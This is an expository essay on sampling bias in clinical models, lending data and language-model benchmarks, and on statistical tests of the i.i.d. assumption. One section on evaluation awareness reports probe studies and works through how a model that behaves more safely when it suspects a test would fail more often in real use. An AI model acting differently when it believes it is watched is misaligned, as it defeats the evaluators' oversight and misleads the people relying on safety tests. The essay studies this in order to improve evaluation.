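Version 2 beat version 1 in all four systems. This is good news for patients, but we can learn little about sampling from it, because Epic changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis as well as letting hospitals train on local data, and no site ran version 2 without local tuning. The new figures also have a selection problem. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and the AUC of 0.82 doesn't cover them.

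Using the model can also change the outcomes researchers test it against. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if a clinician orders a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders can therefore help create the case it predicted. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch to version 2, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. Dutta and colleagues' silent test avoids the effect altogether.

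To measure how much the three-system sample hurt the model's performance, researchers would have to train a second model by the same method on a random sample of US hospital patients, then test both models on the same people. None of these studies included such a model. Deployed systems seldom have one because, as Liu and colleagues point out, collecting medical records that represent the whole country can be too expensive or conflict with privacy rules. Without this comparison, when performance falls in a new place, researchers can't separate the effect of skewed training data from the effects of other differences between the two places.

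A hospital needs to know whether the model works on its own patients, whatever the cause of any failure. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with version 2, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory at 37. At those thresholds, only 13% of the patients flagged at Michigan and 25% at Emory had sepsis. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

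### Where the patients in medical datasets live

Like Epic, other developers of medical models have relied on data from a few places. In *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data*, Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020) reviewed 74 studies from 2015 to 2019 that had trained diagnostic programs, mostly for medical images, on US patients. They could identify the location of at least one group of patients in 56 of the studies. California supplied patients for 22 of these, Massachusetts for 15 and New York for 14. Texas supplied patients for one, and 34 states, including Florida, supplied none. Stanford HAI, which published a summary of the review, reports that 71% of the 56 studies used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and that about 60% used patients only from those states. About a fifth of Americans live in the three states.

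These figures count studies, so they don't show how many patients came from each state or whether a program trained in California makes more mistakes in Ohio. Kaushal and colleagues argue that it might, because diet, income, ethnicity and exposure to chemicals differ from place to place. Those differences are a reason to check, but how much they matter depends on the task. A broken wrist probably looks much the same on an X-ray in both states, but a program that estimates disease risk could easily pick up on local habits.

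Later counts are by country instead of by state. *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities*, a global review, found that more than half of the databases behind clinical AI models came from the United States or China. In *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, Chen, Li and Lin (2026) used studies published up to January 2024 to examine the patients on whom hospitals use such models. Of the 164 studies that gave a location, 29% were from China, 19% were from the United States, and none were from a low-income country.

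Chen and colleagues also compared accuracy. They separated studies in which doctors used a model in the country or city where its developers had built it from studies in which it had crossed a border or moved to another city:

| Where the model was used | Model's accuracy | Doctors' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Where it was developed | 82.9% | 77.3% |
| Elsewhere | 74.1% | 76.3% |

The two rows cover different models with different tasks, so the fall of nearly 9 points is not a drop in any single model's performance. Doctors who judged the same cases as the models did almost equally well in both rows, which suggests that the cases elsewhere were not much harder. If so, the models performed worse because they were used in a new setting, though we can't tell from these data whether the cause was the patients in the training set, different scanners or different ways of recording a diagnosis.

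The review is itself a convenience sample. Chen and colleagues found 510 studies of models in clinical use but excluded 339 that lacked details about the patients or the results. If hospitals with disappointing results are less likely to publish full details, the accuracy figures in both rows are too high.

### Heart attacks in patients whom nobody tested

A dataset can also misrepresent the patients of a single hospital if only some of them have a label. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) examines this for *acute coronary syndrome*, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors can confirm the condition by *catheterisation*, passing a thin tube into the heart's arteries, but they do this only for patients they already suspect of having it. A program trained to detect the condition from electrocardiograms (ECGs) therefore learns only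 from those patients.

Schubert and colleagues used records from the emergency department of a US teaching hospital. They further trained three existing ECG models on patients who had a catheterisation within ten days of their visit (2,437 visits), to predict who would then receive a stent or bypass surgery. They applied the models to 65,854 visits by patients who had neither a catheterisation nor a stress test. Nobody knows which of these patients had blocked arteries, so the researchers checked who died or had another major cardiac event within 30 days.

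The three models had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77 among catheterised patients but 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing, among untested patients. Untested patients with lower predicted risk were more likely to come to harm than those with higher predicted risk.

The explanation starts from the fact that some heart disease doesn't show on an ECG. If a patient has a normal ECG and a doctor orders a catheterisation anyway, the doctor probably has another reason, such as severe chest pain or a worrying blood test. By Bayes' rule, for patients with a given ECG,

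odds of hidden disease among the tested = odds among all × (chance of a test with the disease / chance of a test without it).

Suppose 5% of all patients have hidden disease, whatever their ECG looks like, and another 30% of those with an alarming ECG have disease that the ECG does show. Doctors test 90% of patients with an alarming ECG. Of those with a normal ECG, they test 60% of the patients with hidden disease, who have symptoms, and 2% of the rest. The share of patients with disease is then:

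| ECG | All patients | Tested | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Normal | 5% | 61% | 2% |

A model trained on the tested patients correctly learns that those with a normal ECG are at higher risk, but among untested patients a normal ECG indicates lower risk.

In simulations, Schubert and colleagues found that the reversal occurs only when testing depends on information outside the ECG and the ECG doesn't show some of the disease. With strongly targeted testing, the model ranked untested patients worse than chance once such disease made up 35% to 40% of all cases. Weighting the tested patients by their ECGs did not prevent this. Weights based on the true chances of being tested restored a useful ranking, but they required the information that the simulated doctors had and the model lacked.

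In real data, the researchers could recover only the part of the disease that ECGs show. They trained separate models for different forms of the disease on 14,367 ECGs from a hospital in Chongqing, China, where every patient had had their heart's arteries examined, and applied them to the untested American patients. The models for three kinds of heart attack had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71. The best of these was trained to detect a fully or almost fully blocked artery. Of the tenth of patients with its lowest scores, 2.7% had a cardiac event, compared with 30.5% of the tenth with its highest. A model for *unstable angina*, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUC of 0.31. A model for all the forms together had an AUC of 0.52, because it gave high scores both to patients with signs of a heart attack and to patients with unremarkable ECGs.

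Models trained on a non-random sample of Chinese patients worked moderately well in an American emergency department, while models trained on data from that department failed. The disease a model was trained to detect seems to have mattered more than the country its patients came from.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the AUCs for tested and untested patients refer to different outcomes, and a cardiac event within 30 days is only a rough sign of a missed diagnosis. These problems can't fully explain the effect, since three of the Chongqing models did well on the same patients and outcome. But whether a patient receives a stent also depends on doctors, who may avoid operating on very frail people, and a model could learn that pattern too.

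The theory also doesn't fully explain the results. One of the three successful models was for a kind of heart attack that, like unstable angina, can leave the ECG normal. The angina model may have failed for a simpler reason. Up to 23% of the Chongqing training ECGs without unstable angina came from patients with heart attacks, so the model could perform well by giving low scores to ECGs that look like a heart attack. That would still be an effect of selection, because heart attacks are far rarer among ordinary emergency patients.

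### Loans that nobody made

The same reversal can happen in lending, where only approved applicants have a repayment record. Suppose a bank lends to everyone with a strong credit file, and 10% of these borrowers default. It interviews applicants with weak files and lends to the half who make a good impression, of whom 5% default. Of the half it refuses, 35% would have defaulted. A model trained on the bank's loans will rate applicants with weak files as safer than those with strong ones, although 20% of all applicants with weak files would default if they were given loans.

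If the bank then drops the interviews and relies on the model, it will notice part of the mistake, because applicants with weak files will default four times as often as predicted. But if it also rejects some applicants with strong files because the model rates them as riskier, the bank won't be able to tell from its accounts that most of them would have repaid.

A hospital can learn what happened to some of the patients it didn't test, because those who have heart attacks may come back and the record will show it. A lender can't learn in the same way whether a refused applicant would have defaulted, because there was no loan. The closest substitute is the applicant's record of repaying other lenders, if a credit agency has it. That record is a rough guide, since the other loans may have different sizes and interest rates, and people refused by every lender have no repayment record at all.

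## Are the questions in language-model benchmarks a random sample of anything?

A hospital can test a sepsis model on its own patients. The target population for a general-purpose language model is harder to name, because people ask such models about almost anything. Developers compare language models by their scores on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Some developers now print an error bar beside the score, which raises Fisher's question of what population the sample came from.

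### What an error bar on a score means

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, answers by supposition. The questions in a benchmark count as random draws from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population of questions, and the score estimates how the model would do on all of them. If a model gets a share s of n questions right, the standard error is

√(s × (1 − s) / n),

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. For a model that gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.0126, so the interval is 80%, plus or minus 2.5 points.

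Part of this uncertainty comes from which questions are in the benchmark. The rest comes from the model, which may answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of success on a question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With 1,000 questions, the margin is then 3.1 points if the model answers each question once. Asking each question many times and averaging the results can reduce the margin to 1.8 points but no lower, because the uncertainty from the choice of questions remains. That uncertainty doesn't matter to a reader who cares only about these 1,000 questions and so treats them as the whole population, the first of Berk and Freedman's three ways to treat a convenience sample.

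The simple formula is too optimistic when questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. Miller's correction is

√(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)),

where SE is the simple standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions that share a passage. If a model tends to get such pairs both right or both wrong, most of the products are positive and the error grows. Suppose the 1,000 questions concern 100 passages, with ten questions each. If the scores within a passage have a correlation of 0.3, the margin rises from 2.5 points to 4.8. If the model gets each passage's questions all right or all wrong, it is 7.8. In real results on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points with the correction and 0.44 without it.

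A comparison between two models can be more precise than either model's score, because both models answer the same questions and often get the same ones wrong. Suppose one model scores 80% and another 77% on 1,000 questions. If the scores are treated as independent, the 3-point difference has a margin of error of 3.6 points and could be due to chance. If the two models' scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them question by question reduces the margin to 2.5 points, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

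These formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which needs a fairly large sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) accepts them for benchmarks with thousands of questions but shows that they usually understate the uncertainty badly on small, specialised ones. In the extreme case, a model that gets 20 out of 20 questions right has a standard error of zero by the formula, although a model with a true accuracy of 86% would get all 20 right about one time in twenty.

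Readers also need to check what an error bar shows. The blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* finds that when AI developers plot error bars at all, the bars almost always show one standard error. For the 80% score, such a bar would extend 1.3 points either way and would miss the true value in about a third of repeated samples.

### If nobody drew the questions

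Miller states the assumption openly and does not assess the merits of particular benchmarks. Later statistical work makes the same assumption. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to many models at once, and the software library *evalci* (2026) treats a score as a noisy estimate of "an underlying population quantity". None of this work requires anyone to specify which questions belong to the population.

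Suppose a firm wants a model to do its customers' arithmetic without a calculator, and tests it on 1,000 problems from a school exam that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that work out neatly, and the model gets 80% of the problems right. But half of the problems customers send have awkward numbers, and the model gets only 50% of those right. Its accuracy for customers is therefore 65%, well below the 95% confidence interval of 77.5% to 82.5% calculated by treating the exam problems as a random sample.

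The interval may not even cover the scores the model would get on another benchmark made in the same way. In the ImageNet replication, scores dropped by more than 11 points. Models also did significantly worse on new questions that researchers wrote to resemble those in GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. The likely reason for the GSM8K drop is *contamination*, meaning that some of the original questions or their answers were in the models' training data.

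### How benchmark makers choose their questions

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, studied how researchers choose what goes into benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2018 and 2024, and narrowed these to 445 that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then read the 445.

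Of the benchmarks, 12.3% used only convenience samples. The share that used them at least in part is either 27% or 39%, because the paper describes this figure in two incompatible ways. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and 7.0% used nothing else. The most common approach, used in 55.2%, was to define a range of tasks and deliberately pick items from it. This can cover a subject well, but it doesn't give the items known chances of selection, so the usual margin of error is no more justified than it is for a convenience sample.

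When benchmark makers sampled at random, they often drew from a convenient list. One of the review's examples is a benchmark for rewriting text in an academic style, whose makers took informal passages at random from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. An interval based on those passages would apply to the writing in that collection, but a student's drafts may be quite different.

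Of the papers, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) rightly adds that the differences reported in the other papers may still be real, but readers can't tell whether they are.

The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences, including some of the most widely quoted.

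### Questions chosen because models failed them

Most of the selection described so far takes no account of difficulty, but the questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) were deliberately chosen to be hard. The benchmark contains 2,500 expert-level questions and comes from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. The best models were scoring over 90% on older benchmarks, and the organisers wanted a test that could still separate them. They first gave every proposed question to several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it.

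The version of the paper in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), reports that about 70,000 attempts produced some 13,000 questions that the models failed, which human reviewers then cut to the final set. For a multiple-choice question to qualify, the models only had to do worse on average than guessing. Of the first models tested, OpenAI's o1 scored highest on the full set, at 8.0%, plus or minus 1.1. The paper acknowledges that the low scores are "partially by design".

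The scores weren't zero because models are inconsistent, and some questions passed the filter only by chance. Take again a model whose chance of success on a question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so that it gets half of all submitted questions right. If the organisers ask it each question once and keep only the ones it misses, it will get a third of those right on a second try. If they keep only questions it misses five times in a row, it will get one in seven right, so its score falls from 50% to 14% even though the model hasn't changed. In general, if they keep only questions it misses k times in a row, it will get 1/(k + 2) of them right on the next try.

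A filter of this kind can also distort comparisons between models. A second model that was equally good but had unrelated weaknesses would get half of the surviving questions right and look much better than the first. This effect seems to have been small at the start. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 7.8%, and it can't have been part of the filter because it came out after the questions were public. Models of that period apparently failed on much the same questions.

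Scores have since risen. GPT-5 reached 25.3%. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its own model, lists 57.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. All three could use tools, which may account for part of the rise, and developers have had access to the public questions since early 2025. Even so, the improvement is very large for questions that the best models of the time could not answer.

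The scores of 8% and 74% apply only to questions that a particular group of models got wrong, that somebody thought worth submitting for a prize, and that reviewers liked. About 41% of them are about mathematics. The scores therefore don't estimate the share of expert questions that a model can answer. The margin of error of 1.1 points is the usual one for 2,500 questions, and it covers only questions selected in this way. The first scores were also poor evidence for the "marked gap" between models and human experts that the *Nature* paper reports, because the organisers had removed the questions that models could answer, while at least one human, its author, could answer each question that remained. There was surely a gap, but a test built in this way can't measure its size.

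Whole benchmarks are selected in the same way. Artificial Analysis (2026) combines several tests into an index of model ability, and in September 2026 it dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test, because models had saturated it. This is reasonable for an index meant to distinguish the leading models. But a reader who treats the index as the share of all intellectual work that AI can do will get too low a figure, because tests are removed once models do well on them.

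### Rankings from volunteers' votes

Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023, has no fixed set of questions. Anyone can visit the site, type a request and vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. The operators turn the votes into scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. A model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to win about 64% of their direct contests.

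The requests come from real people, but they are volunteers, like those who answered the notice in the town. They probably include many enthusiasts who enjoy comparing chatbots and few employees with confidential documents to summarise. The site's confidence intervals therefore apply only to how strongly its own visitors prefer one model to another.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes a second kind of selection, in which companies could privately test several unreleased versions of a model on the site and publish the score of only one. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

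Choosing the highest of several scores biases the result upwards even if the versions are identical. Suppose chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 10 points. The better of two identical versions will then score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues tested the mildest case by submitting the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The two confidence intervals overlap, so the gap doesn't indicate a scoring error, but a company free to choose would have published 1069.

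The size of the gain in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it but report it inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena's operators object in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these figures depend entirely on how much the simulated versions differed, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. The operators calculate that picking the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that the gain fades as new visitors vote on the released model. They promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, they would label the released model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes.

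LMArena's operators are right that fresh votes correct the part of the gain that comes from luck, because those votes are a new sample that played no role in the choice. But if the versions really differ, the company ends up with the one that the site's visitors like best, and fresh votes from the same kind of visitor won't remove that advantage. LMArena regards this as a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. Whether other users benefit depends on how far they share the visitors' tastes.

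Singh and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of data from LMArena. As the site's share of the training data rose from nothing to 70%, the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. This is some evidence that gains on the site don't entirely reflect gains in general ability. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the result doesn't establish anything certain about the site itself. That is fair, though ArenaHard's rankings agree closely with the site's.

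LMArena also says that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and were open to every company. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed by the first reply, in which the operators stressed that they publish scores only for released models. He thought this missed the main point, because keeping scores unpublished is what lets a company pick its best result. Neither side is neutral, since LMArena runs the ranking and several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which enters models in it.

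### Questions taken from real use

Evaluators could avoid relying on volunteers by testing models on conversations that people had for their own purposes, but few do. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

A company that runs a chatbot is in the best position to build a benchmark from a random sample, because it can draw conversations at random from its own records. The error bar would then apply to a definite population, such as all users' conversations over a certain period, or only those of users who allow such use. That population would still shift as people learned what newer models can do and began to ask for harder things. Outside researchers usually have to rely on conversations that people chose to share, and people may share a conversation because the answer was unusually good or unusually bad.

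### Can models tell a test from real use?

A benchmark score predicts performance in use only if the model treats test questions like real ones. In the terms used earlier, the two must be exchangeable, meaning that if test questions and real requests were shuffled together, no pattern would distinguish them. Telling the two apart is the game of "Name That Dataset" again, with the model under test as the player. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*.

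*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, on the internal activity of each of six models to distinguish test prompts from prompts in real use. At the best layer of each model, the probe had an AUC above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. Test prompts and real prompts were therefore not exchangeable for these models. But a probe can detect a difference that does not affect the model's answers, just as a logo on a scan identifies the archive without affecting the diagnosis.

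*EvalDetectBench* (2026) gives a model a transcript and asks it directly whether the transcript comes from an evaluation or from real use. The collection has 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use. The researchers produce new evaluation transcripts for each model, so that it judges its own behaviour.

A benchmark that tests whether models can tell evaluations from real use can have a sampling problem of its own. In one such benchmark, ordinary chats make up 76% of the evaluation transcripts but only 56% of those from real use, where long coding sessions are more common. A model could therefore be right 62% of the time by labelling every chat an evaluation and every coding session real use. The benchmark keeps the two formats in separate groups, so each can be scored on its own to remove this cue. Subtler cues, such as the neat wording of exam questions, are harder to remove, though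 they are arguably part of what makes a test recognisable.

Developers sometimes report how often a model voices suspicion during a test. That figure proves little by itself. If a model suspects a test in 90% of tests and also in 85% of real conversations, its suspicion hardly distinguishes the two. If the second figure is 5%, the model can tell them apart well, and its behaviour in tests may be a poor guide. Here is what could follow for a safety test in which the model should refuse dangerous requests:

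| | In tests | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects a test | 90% | 5% |
| Refuses when it suspects a test | 99% | 99% |
| Refuses when it doesn't | 90% | 90% |
| Fails to refuse overall | 1.9% | 9.6% |

The true failure rate is five times the measured one, however many test prompts the evaluator writes. If the model suspected a test 85% of the time in real use, its failure rate in real use would be about 2.4%, and the measured rate would be nearly right. So an evaluator needs to know how often the model suspects a test, both during testing and in real use, and whether suspicion changes what it does. A model that never mentions tests may still be aware of them, since the probes measure internal activity that the model may not put into words.

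Replaying a random sample of real conversations would solve much of this problem, because the prompts would be representative of real use. It works less well for rare and dangerous requests, because the sample may contain none.

### When rankings survive

A good defence of benchmarks is that people mostly use them to compare models. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) develop this defence in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* using *validity theory*, which psychologists devised to decide what one may conclude from a test score. On this approach, each conclusion drawn from a score needs its own assumptions and evidence, because the score is neither valid nor invalid in itself.

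Freiesleben and Zezulka separate three inferences that readers tend to draw from a benchmark score all at once. The first is about performance on more data of the same kind. It requires that the test cases be i.i.d. or a random sample, that there be enough of them, and that developers haven't fitted the model to them. They call the i.i.d. assumption "not directly testable". The second inference is about performance on other benchmarks for the same task, and the third is about performance on the task as people ordinarily understand it, such as recognising what is in a picture.

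For ImageNet, Freiesleben and Zezulka find that the second step fails for scores but mostly succeeds for rankings. In one study, 16 models kept almost exactly the same order on other image tasks. In another, six learning methods that had each improved results on ImageNet produced similar gains when researchers retrained them on ImageNot, a deliberately different collection. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is a reasonable way to track progress in the field, even though its error rates don't carry over to other pictures. But they note that the differences between models shrank when experts allowed several correct labels per picture.

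This evidence comes from image classifiers that were all trained for one task. Language models do many tasks, and developers can favour some over others. Suppose model A gets 85% of neat arithmetic problems right and 40% of awkward ones, while model B gets 80% and 60%. A scores higher on an exam of neat problems, but if a firm's customers send equal numbers of both kinds, B gets 70% right overall and A gets 62.5%. A ranking also doesn't help someone who needs an absolute figure, such as how often a model will comply with a dangerous request.

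Anthropic's comparison of its models with competitors' appears to contain a reversal of this kind. Claude Opus 5.5 beats GPT-6 Astra by 45.5% to 42.8% on one programming test, FrontierCode 2.0, but loses by 62.3% to 65.5% on another, FrontierSWE v2. The two tests may measure different skills, but chance could also explain the disagreement. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*. With so few tasks, even a task-by-task comparison of two models whose results have a correlation of 0.5 has a margin of error of about 8 points, three times Claude's lead.

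## Can a statistical test show that data were not drawn at random?

Statisticians have published many tests of the i.i.d. assumption. These tests check for particular signs that the assumption is false, such as a difference between two samples or a pattern in the order of the records. They often find such signs, but their absence doesn't prove that data are i.i.d., and an i.i.d. sample from the wrong population shows none of them.

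Each test starts from a hypothesis, for example that two samples come from the same distribution. It then gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the hypothesis is true. Researchers usually reject the hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05.

### Comparing two samples

The game of "Name That Dataset" becomes a formal test once somebody works out how well a classifier could do by luck. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the steps:

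1. Take equally many cases from the two samples and label each case with its source.
2. Shuffle them and divide them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the source.
4. Count how many cases in the test part it gets right.
5. Compare this number with what guessing would produce.

If both samples come from the same distribution, the classifier has a 50% chance of being right on each test case. With 1,000 test cases, the expected number of correct answers is 500, and the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 15.8. If the classifier gets 540 right, its score is 40/15.8 = 2.5 standard deviations above the expected number. The one-sided p-value is about 0.006, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

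The cases the classifier assigns most confidently also help show how the samples differ. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes the method as widely used for complex data. It cites a screening programme for diabetic eye disease, where the test detected changes in image quality and in patients' demographics and other illnesses.

A second approach measures similarity directly. A *kernel* is a function that gives a high value to two similar cases and a low value to two dissimilar ones, such as κ(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones. The *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, compares the average similarity within each sample to the average similarity between them:

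MMD² = average κ(x, x′) + average κ(y, y′) − 2 × average κ(x, y).

Here x and x′ are different cases from the first sample, and y and y′ are different cases from the second. If the average similarity is 0.60 within the first sample, 0.50 within the second and 0.48 between them, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.48 = 0.14. It would be close to zero if both samples came from the same distribution. To get a p-value, the researcher pools the cases, reassigns them at random to two groups many times, and counts how often MMD² is at least 0.14. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) shows that the classifier test is almost a special case of the kernel test.

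### How often the tests notice a change

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared such tests on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They altered the test images in ten ways, for example by adding noise, rotating images or removing some from one class, and counted how often each method detected the change.

The best method used a model already trained to classify the images, which gives each image a probability for every class. The researchers compared these probabilities in the old and new data one class at a time with the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves. Because testing ten classes gives ten chances of a false alarm, they reported a difference only if at least one class had a p-value below 0.05/10 = 0.005.

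| New images examined | Model's outputs, one class at a time | Best kernel test | Classifier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 20% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 43% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 61% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | not run | 67% |

These averages combine obvious changes with subtle ones. The change most like sampling bias, removing some or all images of one class, was among the hardest to detect. Even the best method detected it only 7% of the time with 100 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. Each remaining image is ordinary, so a test can detect the change only from the lower share of images in that class.

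Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, closely reproduced the main results of *Failing Loudly*, then tried five tests on a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They altered the table artificially so they would know where it had changed. For the larger changes, a fast version of the kernel test caught 80.4% of changed batches and raised false alarms for 3.2% of unchanged ones. Testing each column separately had worked about as well as the kernel test in the image experiments, but here it raised an alarm for every batch, changed or not. Some columns behaved like identification numbers, and the way the researchers drew the old and new samples made these columns differ every time. When a change affected fewer than 0.6% of the records, neither the kernel test nor its closest rival was reliable.

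*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) reports a smaller comparison, using a network trained to classify aerial photographs. The network's accuracy was 98.2% on new pictures from the same collection and 84.4% on pictures from another one. Tests that compared whole batches generally detected the difference more often as the batches grew from 16 to 64 pictures, though one did well even with 16. Methods that judged one picture at a time often failed to distinguish the two collections, with AUCs of only 0.71 to 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing.

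### Looking for patterns in the order of a dataset

A researcher with only one dataset can test whether the order of its records matters. If the records are exchangeable, every order is equally likely. Suppose a file lists ten patients, and the five with an infection all come first. There are 252 ways to arrange five infected and five healthy patients, and only two of them place one whole group before the other. The p-value is therefore 2/252, or 0.8%. This is called a *permutation test*. For longer files, a computer shuffles the records many times instead of listing every order.

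*Detecting Dataset Drift and Non-IID Sampling via k-Nearest Neighbors* (Cummings, Snorrason and Mueller, 2023) extends the idea to images, text and other data whose similarity can be measured. For each case, the paper's program finds the ten most similar cases and counts how many places away each one is in the file. In a file of 1,000 exchangeable cases, two similar cases should be about 334 places apart on average, like any other two. If similar cases tend to be closer together, something probably changed during collection, or some cases influenced others. The program measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of distances for similar pairs and that for all pairs, then compares this gap with the gaps in shuffled versions of the file.

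They tried the method on 2,500 random CIFAR-10 images, with 250 pictures of aeroplanes inserted in a row halfway through. A real dataset could contain such a cluster if somebody accidentally included many frames from one video. The p-value was low in almost every run, and a separate score for each image showed where the cluster was. The method also detected a gradual change in the mix of classes. On shuffled images it raised no more false alarms than expected.

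A more general test comes from Li, Mueller and Yao (2025), in *A General Test for Independent and Identically Distributed Hypothesis*. It takes the average similarity of all pairs that are at most some number of places apart, compares it with the average for all pairs in the file, and repeats this for every distance. The largest discrepancy is the test result. Li and colleagues compared it with more specialised tests on five sets of data. The table gives the p-values:

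| Data | Cases | General test | Two tests for a sudden change | Test for dependence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly air pollution in Beijing | 400 | 0.000 | 0.001 and 0.196 | 0.00 |
| First 800 MNIST training images | 800 | 0.000 | 0.084 and 0.081 | 0.00 |
| The same images, each reduced to a short list of numbers | 800 | 0.569 | 0.699 and 0.197 | 0.10 |
| Links between European financial institutions | 110 | 0.000 | 0.000 and 0.000 | 0.00 |
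| Emails between researchers | 79 | 0.000 | 0.000 and 0.000 | 0.07 |

The general test was the only one to reject the i.i.d. hypothesis for all four original datasets. No test rejected it for the reduced images, but that is not enough to call them "justified as IID", as Li and colleagues do. The reduced images are the same 800 images in the same order as the full ones, which failed two of the tests, so the reduction may have removed the details that showed the pattern.

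### Betting against exchangeability

Someone who repeats an ordinary test every day as new data arrive will eventually get a false alarm. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) describes a test that avoids this problem by treating evidence as winnings in a fair game.

A gambler starts with a stake of 1. As each case arrives, a program scores how strange it is compared with the earlier ones. A handwritten 7 is strange, for example, if it looks more like the 1s in the file than like the other 7s. If the cases are exchangeable, the newest is equally likely to take any place in the ranking from most to least strange, whatever happened before. (The program breaks ties at random.)

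Suppose the gambler always bets that the next case will be in the stranger half. A win multiplies the capital by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. If the data are exchangeable, a win and a loss are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1 and the game is fair. If the data start to change, strange cases become more common. After 28 wins and 12 losses, the capital is 1.5²⁸ × 0.5¹² = 20.8 times its starting value.

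*Ville's inequality* limits how often this can happen by luck. If the data are exchangeable, the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 times the stake is at most 1/20, or 5%. If the probability were higher, a gambler who stopped at that point would finish with more than 20 × 0.05 = 1 times the stake on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The limit covers the whole game, so the gambler can check the capital after every case without raising the risk of a false alarm above 5%.

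Vovk applied a more elaborate betting strategy to 9,298 handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. The capital grew from 1 to 4.71 × 10¹⁸, but when the digits were shuffled, it fell to 0.0142. On a record of 740 absences at a Brazilian courier company, a different strategy raised the capital to 100.5, and after shuffling it ended at 0.008. Other settings gave as much as 3,447 on the absences. The 5% limit applies to a strategy chosen in advance, so it does not hold if an analyst tries many strategies and reports only the best one.

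The test is slow to react after a long quiet period. If the simple gambler wins 20 of 40 bets, the capital falls to 0.3% of the stake and must grow more than 6,000-fold to reach 20 times the stake. Vovk's remedy is to raise an alarm when the capital reaches c times any of its values since the last alarm. This gives only the weaker guarantee that, with exchangeable data, the average wait for a false alarm is at least c cases. With c = 20, false alarms could therefore come every 20 cases on average, so a system that runs continuously needs a much larger c.

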